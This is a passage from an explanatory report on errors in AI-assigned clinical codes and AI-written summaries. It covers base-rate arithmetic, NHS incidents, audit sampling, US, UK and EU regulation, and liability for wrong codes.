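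The diabetes count is off by only 0.5 percent, because the 450 false codes nearly cancel out the 500 missed patients. For the rare disease, the same false-positive rate makes about five of every six flagged people wrong. Almost everyone is free of a rare disease, so even a tiny error rate among them produces more codes than the disease does. In general:

share of flagged people who have the condition = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

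Here p is the share of people who have the condition, s is the share of those people that the AI finds, and f is the share of everyone else that it wrongly flags.

The harm from the 500 false codes depends on how the codes are used. Trial staff can read 595 records to find 95 patients, which is much better than reading 100,000. Software that automatically wrote to everyone with the code would send 500 people a letter about a disease they don't have. A researcher would greatly underestimate the disease's death rate. If 10 percent of real patients die within a year and 2 percent of the others do, the death rate in the flagged group is about 3.3 percent. The count would also be a poor way to detect a rise in cases, because if real cases doubled to 200, it would rise by only 16 percent.

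Requiring a second, independent sign of the disease greatly reduces the number of false cases. If a laboratory test had the same error rates as the AI, and its errors were unrelated to the AI's, requiring both would leave two or three false cases and still find 90 of the 100 real ones. Requiring two codes from the same AI might barely help, because it may have read the same copied sentence twice.

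### Patients with wrong codes or diagnoses

In 2025 a healthy London man in his mid-20s received an invitation to an eye screening for people with diabetes. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, traced the false diabetes diagnosis to a summary by Annie, a tool that suggests codes and summaries for documents arriving at a doctor's practice. The man had gone to hospital around that time with severe tonsillitis. Annie's summary omitted the tonsillitis and described type 2 diabetes, with drug doses, and chest pain probably caused by heart disease.

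A National Health Service (NHS) representative said that a staff member had noticed the mistake but was distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one. The day after the patient opened the letter, a nurse taking a routine blood sample questioned the diagnosis, and the patient and nurse found the summary together. The patient had worried briefly, but Nolan reports no physical harm. Nolan presumes that the summary led to the invitation but does not establish whether a diabetes code triggered it.

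The summary also gave the hospital's address as "456 Care Road" in "Health City". Anyone who read that line would have doubted the rest of the summary, but someone who saw only a code for type 2 diabetes would have had no reason to doubt it.

Digital Health News' *Thousands of patient records reviewed after GP coding errors* (2025) describes a larger incident that year, in which wrong vaccination codes were found in up to 57,000 records at 337 English practices. No AI involvement has been reported. The codes entered the records when practices used Accurx software to invite patients. Some records showed a vaccine the patient had never received, so that patient would get no reminder. The health secretary said there was "currently no evidence" of harm, and Accurx restricted which codes users could select.

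Harm from such an error is hard to find. The man in London had a strange letter to ask about, but a patient who gets no reminder has nothing to question. If that patient later falls ill, nobody is likely to connect the illness with a wrong code. The small number of documented injuries is therefore weak evidence that wrong codes are harmless. Healthwatch England, a patient watchdog, has similarly warned that wrong drugs and diagnoses in AI-written notes "may persist" unless the patient notices them, according to The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*.

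### Codes, text or both

A system can store only the codes, only the text, or the codes together with the text and evidence behind them.

Codes are compact and quick to search, and two researchers who run the same search on the same data will get the same patients. Most existing software also needs codes, including the guideline reminders that Delvaux and colleagues studied. But if the text behind the codes isn't kept, nobody can check a doubtful code or recode the patient when the vocabulary changes.

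The case for storing only text is that people introduced codes largely because software could not read notes. A capable model can read them and answer a question such as "In which patients did a doctor suspect sepsis and then rule it out?", which ICD-10-CM codes cannot answer. Storing only text also means that nobody has to choose among 200 concepts for blood pressure or keep a list of codes up to date. For a question asked only once, or a trial criterion that no code expresses, having a model read the notes may already be the better method.

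Having a model read the records directly is less convincing as a replacement for codes in general. To count patients with sepsis, the model still has to decide yes or no for each patient, and it can make the same mistakes as a model that assigns the sepsis code A41.9. Its "yes" also has no published definition unless someone writes one. Searching a table of codes for half a million patients takes moments, while the model has to read half a million records again for every new question. A hospital would soon want to store the answers and agree with other hospitals on what they mean, which would amount to building a code system.

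In a fair comparison of code searches with a model's reading of the text, clinicians would first read a random sample of records and decide who has the condition. An evaluator would then check both methods against those decisions, counting the false and missed cases for each, and run the model more than once to see whether its answers change. The result could easily differ between a common diagnosis such as diabetes and one that doctors describe in many ways.

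Free text also has a safety advantage over codes, because today's reminder software acts only on codes. Queen Mary University of London's *Removing erroneous disease codes from the GP record* advises practices to delete a wrong disease code but keep it as free text, so that it no longer interferes with the patient's care. A model that reads the whole record could bring the deleted diagnosis back if it overlooks the note about the deletion, so designers should include such records in their tests.

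Keeping codes, text and evidence together avoids most of these problems. The American Health Information Management Association (AHIMA), which represents coders and other records specialists, asked for something close to this in a letter to CMS. It wants coding tools to show how they reached each code, where the record supports it and the level of confidence, and to mark whether a person or an AI made each decision (AHIMA, 2026). Some of its members report that their tools agree with human coders 70 percent of the time, which would leave reviewers many disagreements to check.

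Storing both the codes and the text costs more and gives more people access to private notes. A hospital can limit that access by sending only the codes to insurers and statistical agencies and keeping the linked text in its own records.

| Use | What to keep | What to do before relying on the codes |
|---|---|---|
| Billing | Codes and evidence | A coder reviews every code that changes the payment |
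| Disease surveillance | Codes, with the text at the hospital | Compare counts with laboratory results |
| Research cohort | Codes and text | Read samples of included and excluded patients |
| Trial recruitment | Text, or a broad set of codes | Staff confirm each candidate |
| Decision support | Codes and evidence | A clinician confirms each new diagnosis or allergy |

### What an audit without errors proves

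Suppose a hospital checks 300 randomly chosen codes against the records and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this happening is:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

| True error rate | Chance of finding no errors in 300 codes |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% |
| 0.5% | 22% |
| 1% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% |

If the hospital audits about 300 codes and finds no errors, it can rule out error rates above about 1 percent by the usual 95 percent standard, because a system with a 1 percent error rate would pass that audit only about once in 20 tries. It can't rule out lower rates. If the system assigns 200,000 codes a year, up to about 2,000 of them could still be wrong. In general, a sample of n codes with no errors rules out rates above about 3/n, so showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 codes.

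The 1 percent limit assumes that reviewers catch every error and that errors are independent. If reviewers notice only 80 percent of errors, the limit rises to about 1.2 percent. One bad note can also produce several wrong codes, so 300 codes from 30 patients are much less informative than one code from each of 300 patients.

The limit applies only to the average error rate across all codes. If six of the 300 codes were for allergies, finding no errors in those six is still compatible with an error rate of 39 percent among allergy codes. A hospital that wants to use the codes for allergy warnings needs a separate sample of allergy codes.

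The same arithmetic applies to government audits. Ferraina's memo sets samples of 35 to 200 patients per Medicare Advantage contract. If CMS drew 35 patients at random and found no unsupported diagnoses, up to 8 percent of the contract's patients could still have one.

### Which records to review

Reviewers find the most errors per hour by starting with codes the AI assigned with low confidence, but they can't estimate the system's overall accuracy from those codes alone.

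| AI's confidence | Codes | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,000 | 200 | 20% |
| High | 9,000 | 90 | 1% |
| All | 10,000 | 290 | 2.9% |

Reviewing all 1,000 low-confidence codes would remove 200 of the 290 errors. Suppose the hospital then installs an AI scribe that writes fluent but sometimes false notes, and wrong codes in the high-confidence group rise from 90 to 450. The low-confidence codes look the same as before, so their reviewers don't notice the increase. A random sample of 300 high-confidence codes would contain about 15 errors instead of three.

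Anyone who combines the samples has to weight them by group size. If reviewers check 300 codes from each group and simply pool the results, they can expect about 63 errors in 600, or 10.5 percent, which is more than three times the true rate. Federal audits show how misleading a targeted sample can be. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Compliance Audit of Specific Diagnosis Codes* targeted nine groups of high-risk diagnoses at one insurer, Geisinger Health Plan, and found no adequate support in 224 of 270 cases, each covering one patient for one year. CMS's audits of payments from 2011 to 2013 found overpayment rates of 5 to 8 percent. The two figures measure different things, but much of the gap arises because the inspector general sampled diagnoses already expected to have errors.

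Neither kind of sample reveals omissions, so reviewers also have to sample patients who lack the code, as in the blind review of anaemia codes. Suppose an AI gives 400 of 10,000 patients a diabetes code, correctly in 380 cases. Reviewers read 300 records from the other 9,600 patients and find three with diabetes. That 1 percent rate suggests the AI missed about 96 patients and found roughly 80 percent of those with diabetes. Because the estimate of missed patients rests on only three cases, the true percentage found could be from about 58 to 95.

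For a rare disease, 300 records without the code would probably contain no missed patients. Reviewers can instead look for clues, such as a drug that doctors prescribe for little else or an abnormal test result without the matching diagnosis. This finds missed patients efficiently, but it can't show how many there are, since some will have none of the clues.

The sample should also include notes for which the AI returned no codes. AHIMA says a tool should get better over time at decisions such as judging that a note needs no code, with people checking the changes.

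### What regulators and payers require

US authorities have mostly applied their existing rules to AI-assigned codes. In February 2026 the inspector general issued compliance guidance for Medicare Advantage. The guidance adds no new requirements, according to the law firm Manatt's *Effective Compliance in Medicare Advantage*. It shows what investigators will look for. Arnold & Porter's *OIG's Managed Care Compliance Roadmap* (2026) reports that the guidance lists AI-generated prompts that encourage unsupported coding as potentially abusive. Such a prompt could resemble the yes-or-no question about anaemia in the earlier caesarean example.

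Frier Levitt, another law firm, concludes from the guidance that a review programme using AI to search old records can't only add codes that raise payments, and that a provider or vendor that learns a code is unsupported should normally submit a deletion.

CMS has set a clearer limit for its own audits. Ferraina's memo from January 2026 allows AI to support coders but leaves every decision that could lead to an overpayment finding to certified human coders. This rule does not cover the hospitals and insurers that submit the codes. For them, CMS has so far invited comments, through a notice in the Federal Register (2026), on how AI suggestions should appear to reviewers and how tools can prevent errors.

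AHIMA said that no AI should make coding decisions alone. Its members have an interest in that position, but one of their experiences supports it. A large health system used an AI tool to refund wrongly charged patients, but the tool lacked proper limits and refunded everyone.

CMS has also reduced the reward for searching old records for diagnoses. Starting with care in 2026, it no longer counts most diagnoses found this way that aren't linked to a visit, according to the software company Cozeva's *CMS 2027 Final Notice*. On November 16, 2026, CMS proposed further changes to the audits, with comments due in January. It estimates that these changes could recover about $9 billion for each year of payments, according to EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026).

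In England, trained coders still code hospital stays by hand, according to the Health Research Authority's *Using AI/ML to automate clinical coding within the NHS* (2026). It describes a project to train models on NHS records and have coding teams review the output. An ethics committee approved the project in May. Hospitals already audit their coding under national guidelines, as a policy from the Royal Wolverhampton NHS Trust (2024) sets out, and these audits work the same way whether a person or a model chose the code.

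AI scribes have more specific rules. NHS England last updated the technical advice in its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* (2025) in July 2026. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, clinicians must review and validate a scribe's output before it enters the record. The Next Web reports that the UK's medicines and devices regulator has not classified scribes as medical devices. Annie, which processes documents, is registered in the lowest-risk class of device. Nolan explains that a tool may need to be registered in a higher class if clinicians rely on its output for decisions about care.

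EU rules also depend on what the software is for. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software that supplies information for diagnosis or treatment generally needs an assessment by an outside body, while software for purely administrative work is usually not a medical device. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats devices that need such an assessment as high-risk. The same coding model could therefore fall outside the device rules when sold for hospital statistics but within them when it feeds an allergy alert. A hospital that reuses billing codes for alerts should check whether the vendor intended or tested the tool for that use.

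### Who is liable for a wrong code

A wrong code leads to different kinds of liability depending on whether it raises a payment or injures a patient. In Medicare Advantage, the insurer must return an overpayment because it received the money. Frier Levitt notes that providers and vendors can limit their own exposure by correcting the code in time for the insurer to meet its deadline.

US providers carry most of the risk for injuries. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) reports Brian Anderson's view that providers are liable in most states when something goes wrong with an AI tool they use. Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, thinks liability is less clear for AI agents that act on their own. Utah is considering shared liability, and Doctronic, a company testing AI-assisted prescription renewals there, has taken out malpractice insurance.

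The American Medical Association wants to change this, arguing that responsibility should fall on whoever is best placed to understand and prevent a risk. Its October 2026 framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. It also targets indemnification clauses, contract terms that can make a customer cover the vendor's losses, as Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*. Courts have had little chance to test these ideas. Brady found no public malpractice cases involving AI scribes as of September, though a physician and lawyer he interviewed warned that this "doesn't mean there are zero".

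Clinicians in England likewise remain fully responsible for the accuracy of their records, according to Digital Health News' *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes*. In the EU, a new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It compensates people injured by defective products, so it could apply if a missing allergy code led to a severe reaction, but not if a coding error inflated a hospital bill.

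Making the clinician responsible does not make the error easier to see. In the London case, a reviewer spotted the mistake in the summary, but the false diagnosis still entered the record. Under the American Medical Association's principle, a vendor would be responsible for an outdated code list, a hospital for using billing codes in allergy alerts without testing them, and a doctor for confirming a diagnosis the patient clearly didn't have. To tell these cases apart, investigators would need the source text and version records that a hospital should already keep, as well as the code the AI proposed and the name of the person who accepted it.
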